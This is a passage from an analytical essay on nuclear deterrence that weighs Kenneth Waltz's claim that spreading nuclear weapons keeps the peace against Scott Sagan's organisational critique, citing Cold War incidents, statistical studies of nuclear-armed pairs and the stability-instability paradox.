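Even then, the attacker needs near-perfect reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee destroying them all. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten weapons, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. At 99 percent, it is still about 10 percent. Assuming that any surviving weapon reaches its target, the attacker would need to destroy each weapon with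 99.99 percent reliability to meet the 0.1 percent limit in the earlier example.

In the Cuban case, such odds made Washington more careful but did not rule out an attack. The National Interest points out that the United States would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October if the two sides had not reached a settlement, even though it believed that some of the missiles would be operational by then.

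Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, wanted to deter the Soviet Union by being able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of its population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such estimates of the damage needed for deterrence absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

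Waltz used China as his example of a weak state facing a strong one. A 1979 estimate put China's forces at 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and suggested that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough, because Soviet leaders could not be sure that Moscow would survive. Waltz's small forces have few launch sites, unlike the victim with 500 in Burns's example, so their survival depends almost entirely on concealment.

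If some of a state's weapons are sure to survive an attack, it can wait before responding, which meets the second requirement. On the third, Waltz argued that a state able to build nuclear weapons must have skilled people to look after them, and that a small arsenal is easier to control than a large one. Every nuclear state had gone through a period with crude weapons, and none had lost control of them. This is the weakest part of the case, because a state may want to avoid an accident and still be unable to, and one that hides its weapons in many places has to trust more people with them. Sagan based much of his reply on the failings of the organisations that handle the weapons.

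### From bipolarity to the weapons

Waltz had not always thought nuclear weapons so important, as MacDonald (2018) shows in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?* In 1959 he thought they might prevent some wars but would leave the causes of war in place. In 1979, in *Theory of International Politics*, he treated them as a secondary reason for a peace that rested mainly on bipolarity. In his 1981 paper he called them "the second force working for peace" and still gave the simplicity of a two-power world as one of his reasons for optimism. An essay from E-International Relations therefore reads too much into that paper when it says he ranked nuclear fear above bipolarity by 1981.

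In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) still called bipolarity a major reason for the peace, but he now found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone accounted for it. The superpowers distrusted each other so deeply that in earlier times one of their crises might well have led to war. His theory separates the structure of the international system, meaning the lack of a world government and the number of great powers, from the features of individual states, which he called the unit level. Weapons belong to the unit level, and he wrote that "a unit-level change has dramatically reduced a structural effect." Great powers had historically fought more wars than small ones, but he now saw war mostly among poor and weak states.

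Waltz also distinguished between relative and absolute weapons. The value of a state's tanks depends on how many its rival has. But once a state is assured of being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, he argued, more warheads make it no safer and make no one else less safe. The superpowers kept building them anyway, which Waltz admitted was a puzzle that he thought only their domestic politics could explain. This is awkward for his argument, because the two states with the longest experience of mutual deterrence acted as though numbers still mattered.

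In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that offered security at a reasonable cost. Waltz and Sagan set out the two sides of the argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which they expanded in 2003. By the second edition, The National Interest notes, Waltz had added that small conventional forces were now equivalent to large ones, because nobody could use large ones against a nuclear power. He had claimed much less in 1981, when he thought Israel would still need an army to hold land that was not clearly its own.

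The more reliably nuclear weapons deter attack, the more they also protect aggressors that have them. Waltz wrote that if the United States had thought Iraq had a few bombs when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it would have had to respond differently, perhaps with only an embargo. That might have avoided a larger war, but it could have left Kuwait under Iraqi occupation.

The end of the Cold War removed bipolarity, one of the two causes to which Waltz attributed peace. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he expected China and Japan to become great powers and the world to become multipolar again. In 1981 he had been reassured partly by the absence of new great powers. Now he thought it fortunate that new ones were rising in a nuclear world, because nuclear weapons "keep the peace among those who enjoy their protection". He said that China had only five to seven missiles able to hit almost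 any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that the United States would trust its count of them enough to risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego. The National Interest's *A TNI Classic* recalls a 2010 debate in which he called nuclear weapons "the weapons that have caused sixty-five years of peace".

MacDonald thinks this rescue ruins the theory. If nuclear weapons keep the peace whether there are one, two or several great powers, then the number of great powers no longer explains the peace. And if one feature of states can override the structure of the system, democracy or trade might override it too. This criticism of Waltz's general theory seems right. But the rescue also gives Waltz a much bolder answer to whether deterrence can replace a balance among many powers, because his answer no longer depends on there being only two.

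John Mearsheimer, an American theorist who starts from assumptions similar to Waltz's, does not go so far. He thinks that great powers seek security by weakening their rivals. Krieger and Roth trace much of the disagreement to the two theorists' views of nuclear weapons. Waltz came to believe that these weapons give their owners absolute security. Mearsheimer is less sure, so he expects states to keep seeking safety through attack.

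### Which premises does the claim about numbers need?

The strong version of the argument is that the number of great powers stops mattering once each has assured retaliation. For this to be true, some of each power's weapons must survive any first strike and get through any defences. The damage they could do must outweigh anything an attacker might gain, and the attacker must think there is a real chance that the victim will fire. These conditions must hold between every pair of powers that might fight.

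The bold version does not depend on bipolarity or on Waltz's claim that allied forces do not add up. If several middle-sized states did combine into a third superpower, a state with well-hidden missiles could deter it like any other. Burns's worry about a joint disarming strike is harder to dismiss. Waltz's reasons for his claim were mostly about the difficulty of building and controlling a shared force, and they don't rule out a joint attack by separate forces. Concealment does more to prevent such an attack, because extra attackers don't help if none of them can find the missiles, though they could help if each has found a different part of the force.

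Much of the 1981 paper supports a more modest forecast, that gradually adding a few more nuclear states would do more good than harm. Waltz argued that very unstable governments seldom start programmes that take many years to produce results. He expected the superpowers to stay out of other states' nuclear crises, and new nuclear states to learn caution as the old ones had. He could be wrong about all of this in Libya or Pakistan without affecting deterrence between established nuclear powers. A working missile defence would undermine the bolder version of his argument even if these claims were all correct.

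The speed at which nuclear weapons spread matters because a new nuclear state cannot at first be sure of retaliating after an attack. Suppose each newcomer needs ten years to build a force that can survive an attack. If one state acquires nuclear weapons every five years, about two are vulnerable at any time. If ten acquire them at once, all ten are vulnerable together, and some may be one another's enemies.

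During those years a stronger rival may be tempted to attack preventively, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981. Waltz argued that such attacks achieve little, since an early strike leaves the victim free to start again and a late one risks nuclear retaliation. He thought Israel's attack had only made Arab states more determined and more secretive. But he did not want nuclear weapons to spread quickly or the United States to promote their spread. He wanted the United States to judge each case separately, sometimes pressuring a state that was building nuclear weapons and sometimes quietly letting it go ahead.

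## Why did Scott Sagan reply that more would be worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, agreed that every nuclear state has good reasons to look after its weapons, but he doubted that this tells us much about what will happen to them. In his half of the book he wrote with Waltz, he argued that the military organisations that store, guard and would fire the weapons have habits and interests of their own. What a state ought to do is therefore a poor guide to what its forces will do. In *A nuclear Iran*, the record of a later debate with Waltz, Sagan (2007) described the people in charge as "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations".

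Sagan drew on organisation theory, the study of how large organisations make decisions. No large organisation can weigh every option, so its members follow routines and often accept the first solution that seems good enough. They look for problems where they have found them before. They focus on narrow goals and lose sight of their purpose. The parts of an organisation compete for money and independence, so a choice that suits one military command may harm the country.

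Sagan's argument applies even to a state with sensible leaders, so it differs from the claim that some leaders are too foolish or unstable for deterrence to work. Waltz had suspected critics of looking down on third-world governments, but Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States. He considered the country a hard test for his theory because it had a highly professional military under firm civilian control. If the problems appeared there, he expected them to be worse in states where officers run the government or civilians fear a coup.

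Sagan's requirements for stable deterrence differ slightly from Waltz's. Besides survivable forces and safe weapons, he required that nobody attack preventively while a rival is still arming.

### Who wants a preventive war?

Sagan thought officers were more likely than civilians to favour preventive war. They tend to expect war sooner or later, which makes fighting now look better than fighting later. Their training defines victory as defeating the enemy's forces, so they give less weight to diplomatic and political damage. They prefer to attack because it lets them follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. They are also not responsible for governing the defeated country afterwards.

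President Truman rejected preventive war. In April 1950, NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, advised against it because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and would be repugnant to many Americans and their allies. That September, Truman fired the commandant of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for advocating preventive war to the press.

Other officers kept arguing for preventive war in private. In August 1953, General Nathan Twining of the air force warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on "a small group of proven barbarians". An Air War College study called Project Control proposed taking over Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. In November 1954, Admiral Arthur Radford,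 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

President Eisenhower rejected these ideas. By Sagan's account, he had no moral objection to preventive war, but he could not see what the United States would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

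China twice faced a similar threat. In the early 1960s, the US Joint Chiefs thought conventional bombing could destroy China's nuclear sites but still recommended considering nuclear weapons. American officials asked the Soviet Union to join the attack or at least stand aside. It refused, and fear of Soviet retaliation helped to stop the plan. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared its own attack, making mock bombing runs against targets built to resemble Chinese nuclear facilities. The Politburo did not approve the attack, partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

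Waltz answered that soldiers are no more eager than civilians to use force in a crisis. The Korean War offers some support for this. When China entered the war in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb there. Sagan accepted the point about crises but thought preventive war was different. Waltz also argued that even a rudimentary arsenal makes a preventive attack too dangerous. But senior American officers were still proposing to attack the Soviet Union in 1954, five years after it tested its first bomb.

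Still, civilians refused each time, so these cases show what officers wanted rather than what states did. Civilian control does not guarantee restraint, since an elected government ordered Israel's attack on Iraq's nuclear facility in 1981. Sagan's best example of a military getting its way is Pakistan in 1965, when neither Pakistan nor India had nuclear weapons. Pakistan's government, which was under military control, attacked India to seize Kashmir before India could complete an expected build-up.

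A military that prefers to strike first can also provoke an attack even if it never carries out its strike. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, points out that a rival may notice the preparations and decide to fire before they are finished.

### Why don't states automatically build forces that survive?

Waltz thought states could easily build nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, because "no state wants delicate forces". Sagan replied that a state's air force might build delicate forces even if the state doesn't want them. Concrete shelters and missile trains use up money that could buy more bombers. Protecting a force may also require new units that compete with the old ones. Officers who expect to strike first also see little need for weapons that can survive an attack.

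In the mid-1950s, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The routine came from the Second World War, when enemies could not attack American long-range bomber bases. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, including Wohlstetter, showed that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers at the overseas bases. Air force rules increased the danger by requiring the command to crowd facilities together on each base to save on pipelines and roads. The command's officers resisted change because they feared outside interference and embarrassment in front of Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed them and briefed senior air force leaders.

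The navy's leaders did not want Polaris, the missile submarine that became the safest part of the American force. They worried that it would take money from traditional navy programmes, and even submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. Supporters within the navy had to seek backing from a committee of outside civilians. As late as 1956, General Curtis LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the air force's weapons, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile.

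Routines can also reveal a hidden force. When Soviet crews secretly installed missiles in Cuba in 1962, they laid out the air defence batteries in the same star-shaped pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognised it. In the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to a missile submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. The navy had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. An American submarine, the *Halibut*, found and tapped the cable, and the United States could then keep an attack submarine behind each Soviet missile submarine on patrol in the Pacific.

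Such mistakes matter a lot for the small forces Waltz had in mind, because concealment is nearly all that protects them. Dummy weapons, for example, won't fool an enemy if guards put triple fences around only the real ones. Soviet crews built such fences around their missile silos, which helped American analysts find the sites.

Waltz could reply that only a few weapons need to survive an attack. The superpowers had built far more, which Waltz blamed on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan asked why, if fuzzy thinking could make a force too large, it could not also make one too vulnerable.

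If assured retaliation takes this much organisational effort, two rivals don't have it just because both have the bomb. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) collects what American analysts thought of the Soviet force in the early 1960s. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, counted six or seven operational missiles in 1961, with three or four more at test sites, and found the bombers at a very low state of alert. Andrew Marshall, who had seen the secret targeting intelligence, later called the Soviet force "sitting ducks". James Schlesinger, a future defence secretary, wrote a few months before the Cuban missile crisis that an American first strike would remain a credible threat for four or five years. On these estimates, perhaps only the United States could count on being able to retaliate, twelve years after the first Soviet test.

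China took even longer. It tested a bomb in 1964 but did not have a secure force until the early 1980s, even though it had fought the Soviet Union on their border and received nuclear threats in 1969. Technical problems and the Cultural Revolution explain part of the delay. Sagan also blamed the officers in charge of the missiles, who kept asking for more missiles and did little to protect the ones they had. China did not successfully camouflage its missiles or base them in caves until after Mao approved a weapons institute's recommendations in 1975.

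That is a gap of about 17 years. If every new nuclear state took as long, and one arrived every five years, three or four would be vulnerable at any time, rather than the two in the earlier example.

But no rival tried to destroy either country's nuclear force during those years. This fits Waltz's argument that an attacker needs near certainty of success, and that estimates like Kaysen's do not provide it. Sagan's evidence shows that states build secure forces late and with difficulty, but not that vulnerable forces fail to deter. Still, a state that knows its force is vulnerable has more reason to fire early.

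### What is a normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied nuclear power plants, chemical works, oil tankers and other hazardous technologies. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. In a system with both features, a small fault can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even though nobody can predict which one will happen.

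A large nuclear force has both features. It combines sensors, communications, bombers and missiles, and its designers make it fast so that it can retaliate under attack.

The usual remedy is to add backups, but every backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Doubling the parts from 20 to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780, by the same formula that counts pairs of powers. Sagan added that organisations learn badly from their mistakes. Senior officers find it convenient to blame the operators, so operators have good reason not to report what went wrong. Loyalty to the unit can also encourage cover-ups.

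Sagan's best example of a dangerous backup is at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether the line had failed or an attack had begun, so the air defence command installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own warning and kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead. The bomber was also part of the airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear weapons.

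Nobody had considered what would happen if the bomber crashed and one of its bombs went off. The sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and the radar and the bomber would both have gone silent, so all the warnings would have falsely indicated an attack. In January 1968 a B-52 did crash near the base, though without a nuclear explosion. Civilian leaders ended the airborne alert that year, but the command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

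Several similar incidents happened in October 1962. As the Cuban crisis began, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Nobody had thought about how the launch would look to Soviet intelligence if it knew about the other nine. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

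On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off alarms elsewhere, and at an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, signalling to pilots that war might have begun. They were on their way to their aircraft when an official drove onto the runway to stop them.

Three days later, the air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a tape simulating an attack, and a satellite had come into view at about the same time. The officers in the control room mistook the exercise for a real attack and learned of the mistake only when no missile hit Tampa. Sagan found that the commands did not change the relevant procedures after the crisis and repeated many of the same risky operations during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

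Waltz answered that every nuclear state had controlled its early, crude weapons, even when relations with its rivals were at their worst, and he did not see why newcomers should find it harder. Sagan thought they would have less money for safety devices and, if they kept their programmes secret, less outside scrutiny. UN inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought such a weapon might go off if it fell from a desk. New nuclear states would also have less time to check a warning. The superpowers had hours in the age of bombers, but neighbours such as India and Pakistan have had only minutes from the start.

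During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised commanders to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. Losing contact with the capital might have been enough to convince them. On 28 January, American bombs blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington to ask whether it was nuclear. The Iraqi commanders did not mistake it for a nuclear attack, but Sagan argued that they could have.

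Waltz also doubted that a civil war would lead anyone to use nuclear weapons. "Who would they aim at?" he asked. This addresses the fear of deliberate use, but a gun battle at a storage site could set off a weapon by accident.

Waltz had a stronger case when he argued that small arsenals are easier to control. Sagan recommended that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states, which kept their weapons in pieces, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. But weapons stored this way take longer to use and may be easier to destroy if an enemy finds them. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, recall Wohlstetter's warning that dispersal, mobility and higher alert make a deliberate attack less likely but an unintended war more likely. A state may therefore have to give up some safety so that its weapons can survive an attack.

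### How should a lucky escape count?

Some of the dispute is about facts that historians can investigate, such as whether officers favour preventive war more than civilians do, when China's missiles became hard to find, and who could fire a particular weapon. But historians could agree on every detail of the Tampa alarm and still disagree about what it proves. Sagan sees it as evidence that the system failed and luck prevented a disaster. A follower of Waltz can say that the officers waited because everyone dreaded nuclear war, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

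A 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is most dangerous when a government expects to lose its weapons if it waits. A government with missiles safely at sea can wait to see whether Tampa is hit. Assured retaliation therefore protects against some accidents as well as deliberate attack. It would have helped less at Malmstrom, where the officers had given themselves the power to decide.

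The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose there have been 20 serious crises between nuclear states. The chance of getting through all of them without nuclear war would be 98 percent if the risk in each was 0.1 percent, and still 50 percent if it was 3.4 percent. The record we have is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Over the next hundred crises, though, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 10 percent at the lower risk and 97 percent at the higher one.

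Near misses are some extra evidence, but it is hard to say how much. If the Tampa report could have led to a launch only after three more independent mistakes, each with a one in ten chance, the risk was one in a thousand. Perrow's theory gives a reason to doubt that the mistakes would have been independent. At Thule, for example, one crash could have made every safeguard give a false reading at once.

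*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) reported that several studies testing the two theories against each other favoured Waltz. Bradley Thayer judged Waltz's basic argument stronger. David Karl and Devin Hagerty examined newer nuclear rivals, where Sagan's theory should have done well, and found that events fitted Waltz's predictions better.

Knopf accepted this result but thought it was a poor basis for policy. He quoted Peter Feaver's remark that a theory that predicted peace correctly 99.5 percent of the time would belong in the social science hall of fame, but would still be wrong the other 0.5 percent of the time. Peter Lavoy, who sided with Waltz on many points, also thought that governments had to worry about the exceptions. Knopf thought the two theories fit together. Fear of retaliation explains why nuclear states usually avoid war, and organisational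 failures may explain the cases where they don't. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it means that Sagan could be right about the danger even if he is wrong about most crises.

In *Waltz Responds*, a later reply to Sagan, Waltz pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread far more slowly than people once feared. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might have them by 1975, but the number peaked at ten and settled at nine. Slow spread eases Sagan's problem because fewer inexperienced organisations handle nuclear weapons at once, but each still has to learn to do so safely.

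The National Interest's review of the debate pointed to an important concession by Sagan. If his objection is to badly run forces, then a world of well-run, survivable ones could be quite stable, which is the heart of Waltz's case. Sagan's argument therefore shows that the number of states with nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how many have assured retaliation, not that deterrence needs five great powers or any other number. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and Narang and Sagan doubt that the conditions for stable mutual deterrence clearly hold in any pair except the United States and Russia.

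## What does the record of nuclear-armed states show?

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other at least three times, but never in an all-out war. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir in 1999 and 2025. Waltz credited nuclear weapons with this restraint. His claim is hard to test because few states have ever had them, and because most of the record comes from the Cold War, which had other features that might have kept the peace.

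### Do nuclear pairs fight less?

The usual test compares pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons with all other pairs, year by year. Robert Rauchhaus did this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had the weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were more likely, so the results partly support both Waltz and his critics.

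Earlier work had suggested that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely than other pairs to go to war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the test with methods they thought more suitable. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

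There are too few cases to get such a figure by counting wars. Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021) covers 167 countries from 1954 to 2010, with 566,221 pair-years (one pair of states observed for one year). Only 44 pairs ever consisted of two nuclear states, and they accounted for 1,115 pair-years, or 0.2 percent of the total.

If one ordinary pair of states in 10,000 goes to war in any given year, the expected number of wars in 1,115 pair-years is about 0.1. There would then be an 89 percent chance of seeing no wars even if nuclear weapons had no effect. A 2.7-millionfold reduction in that rate would mean one war in 27 billion pair-years, which 44 pairs would take about 600 million years to accumulate.

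The absence of wars also causes problems for the usual statistical methods. A regression estimates how much each feature of a pair of states raises or lowers the odds of war. If a category contains no wars, the best-fitting estimate is that war is impossible in that category, and the software may fail or return an enormous, nearly meaningless number, which is probably how a figure in the millions arises. Adding one case can then reverse the finding. The fighting at Kargil in 1999 killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. If it counts as a war, nuclear pairs have fought one war in 1,115 pair-years, nine times the ordinary rate in this example.

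Most of the pairs without nuclear weapons are also a poor comparison. The peace between Tanzania and Turkey, for example, is little help in understanding India and Pakistan. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale, where zero means no military dispute, nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. It is more likely that powerful states and states with enemies are the ones that build nuclear weapons than that the weapons increase conflict twenty-five times over. Five of the 44 nuclear pairs account for roughly 85 percent of the conflict among nuclear states, and 25 had none.

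Bell and Miller controlled for each pair's earlier conflicts, which deals with some of this. They also found more low-level conflict when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, apparently because such states expand their interests. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data, objecting that Bell and Miller had pooled pairs of states that were too different. In the reanalysis, the emboldening effect proved fragile, but there was a robust deterrent effect, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes.

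Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007) avoided most of the irrelevant pairs by studying only international crises. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, they found that crises involving nuclear states were more likely to end without violence, and that the likelihood of war kept falling as more nuclear states were involved. These results fit Waltz's argument quite well, but they don't show how often crises occur. If nuclear weapons halved the share of crises that turned violent but doubled the number of crises, the number of violent crises would stay the same.

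With even fewer cases, the results depend heavily on how researchers classify each one. Matthew Kroenig studied 26 disputes between nuclear states and concluded that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. If so, the relative size of arsenals would matter even between states that could both retaliate. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that the result did not hold under reasonable changes to the coding and the model.

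The better-designed comparisons tend to support Waltz on one point, that states are more careful about attacking a nuclear power, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much more careful they are.

### Was it the weapons or the two superpowers?

Bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the Cold War which of them kept the peace, or whether either did.

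A proper test of whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace would need cases where only one was present. Modern history has no case of two dominant powers without nuclear weapons. Since 1991 there have been nuclear weapons without bipolarity, and the great powers have still not fought one another, which suggests that bipolarity was not essential. But for much of that time the United States was so strong that no other state could hope to defeat it, which may also have kept the peace.

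Long periods of peace also occurred among several great powers before nuclear weapons existed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes the nineteenth century as "extraordinarily peaceful" compared with what came before. Europe's great powers did not fight each other between 1871 and 1914. An observer in 1913 could have made a good case that railways, trade or the alliance system had ended great-power war.

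The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that the peace after 1945 would probably have held without the bomb. He gave four reasons:

1. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and hardly anyone who remembered it wanted another.
2. The two states able to start a new world war had won the last one and were fairly content with the result.
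3. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest.
4. Leaders now believed that a limited war could grow into a long and ruinous one, with or without nuclear weapons.

This list requires the powers that could start a world war to be satisfied with the status quo and afraid of another such war, but it does not require exactly two great powers. Mueller knew that the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second, and he blamed the states that still wanted to expand.

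Mueller also thought that American industry was a sufficient deterrent. During the war the United States raised its industrial output by 15 percent a year with eight million men out of the labour market, and it sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. Stalin therefore knew what the country could do once it mobilised. Even if his army had overrun Western Europe, he could not have stopped the Americans from building up their forces and coming back. Mueller compared Stalin's position to Japan's after Pearl Harbor.

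The comparison also weakens Mueller's argument, because Japan attacked anyway. Industrial strength deters only an enemy that expects a long war. A nuclear missile can destroy a capital on the first day, so an aggressor that hopes to win quickly has much more reason to fear it.

Mueller's argument about Soviet intentions is stronger. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, a later restatement, he cited the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the Warsaw Pact's records and found that all its war scenarios began with a NATO attack. If Moscow never wanted to invade, nuclear weapons had nothing to deter. Mueller now called them "extra insurance against an unlikely calamity", conceding that they might matter against a future Hitler.

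Cold War governments did not behave as though nuclear deterrence alone would prevent war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact both spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack by the other.

### Is the peace even unusual?

All of these explanations assume that the peace since 1945 needs explaining. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this assumption by calculating how often such a peace would occur if nothing about war had changed. The calculation, which he first published in 2018, uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Most were fairly small and a few were very large, a pattern in which long, relatively peaceful periods occur by chance.

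Clauset counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping each war's start date but drawing its size at random from the historical record, so that large wars were no less likely after 1945 than before. About 62 percent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003.

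He also ran the simulations forward and found that, if large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, it would take about 100 years after 2003 for the peace to become statistically distinguishable from luck. With no large wars after 2003, a possibility that Russia's war in Ukraine has since ruled out, it would have taken only a few decades less.

These results don't refute the theory of a nuclear peace. Clauset concluded that some change might have occurred after 1945, but not a dramatic one. But he counted wars of every kind. Most involved at least one state without nuclear weapons, and Waltz's theory does not predict that those wars would stop. A large effect confined to a few dozen pairs of nuclear-armed states could easily go undetected in a worldwide count.

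### Can nuclear safety encourage smaller wars?

If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Glenn Snyder made this argument in 1965, and strategists now call it the stability-instability paradox. Robert Jervis doubted this would hold in practice, because a state starting a small war could never be sure of keeping it small.

The game theorist Robert Powell later put both points into one model, which Bailo and Goldsmith describe. An attacker chooses how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning if the war stays limited, but it also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance of winning, *e* the chance of escalation, *G* the value of winning and *L* the loss in a nuclear war. The attacker's expected gain is

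(1 − *e*)*pG* − *eL*.

Suppose that *G* is 1 and *L* is 100, and that the attacker can choose between a raid and an invasion.

| | Raid | Invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 80% |
| Escalation risk when relations are unstable | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected gain | 0.30 | −1.22 |
| Escalation risk when relations are stable | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Expected gain | 0.39 | 0.60 |

When escalation is a serious danger, the attacker prefers a raid to an invasion. If that danger falls to a tenth of what it was, invasion becomes the better choice. Snyder's paradox is that the safer the nuclear relationship, the larger the conventional war a state can risk starting.

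Powell's model also allows nearly the opposite. A weak state that cares a lot about a dispute may start a small war because the nuclear danger is high, expecting that danger to stop its stronger rival from using its full force. Both versions predict fighting between nuclear states, so the fighting alone does not show which is right.

**China and the Soviet Union, 1969.** In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. The clashes stayed limited, and the two governments opened border talks that autumn. Snyder's version fits the case poorly, because China's nuclear force was not yet secure and Soviet officers were preparing to attack it.

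The timing gives the paradox some support. Bailo and Goldsmith's data show little conflict between China and the Soviet Union from 1949 to 1964, when only the Soviet Union had the bomb, and much more after China acquired its own. But the two countries had been allies for the first part of that period and had fallen out before China's first test. Tension subsided after about two decades, and its longer-run level was not very different from that before 1949. Good Authority gives Waltz's side, that Chinese foreign policy arguably became more accepting of the status quo once China had the bomb. That could be true of the following decades, but not of 1969, when the two countries fought along their border.

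In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. India drove them back over about two months but kept its forces on its own side of the line. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the conflict did not become a full-scale war.

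Two specialists on South Asia disagree about why India showed restraint. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have. He admits that he infers this without clear public statements from the people involved. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question.

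In one statistical study, researchers compared India and Pakistan with an artificial pair, a weighted mixture of pairs of states that were not both nuclear-armed, chosen so that its record of conflict before 1990 resembled the real one. After 1990, the year by which they judged that Pakistan had nuclear weapons, the real pair had more conflict than the artificial one, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. They found no such increase for China and India or for North Korea and the United States. Even the India-Pakistan result is open to doubt, because an insurgency had broken out in Indian-held Kashmir at about the time Pakistan got the bomb.

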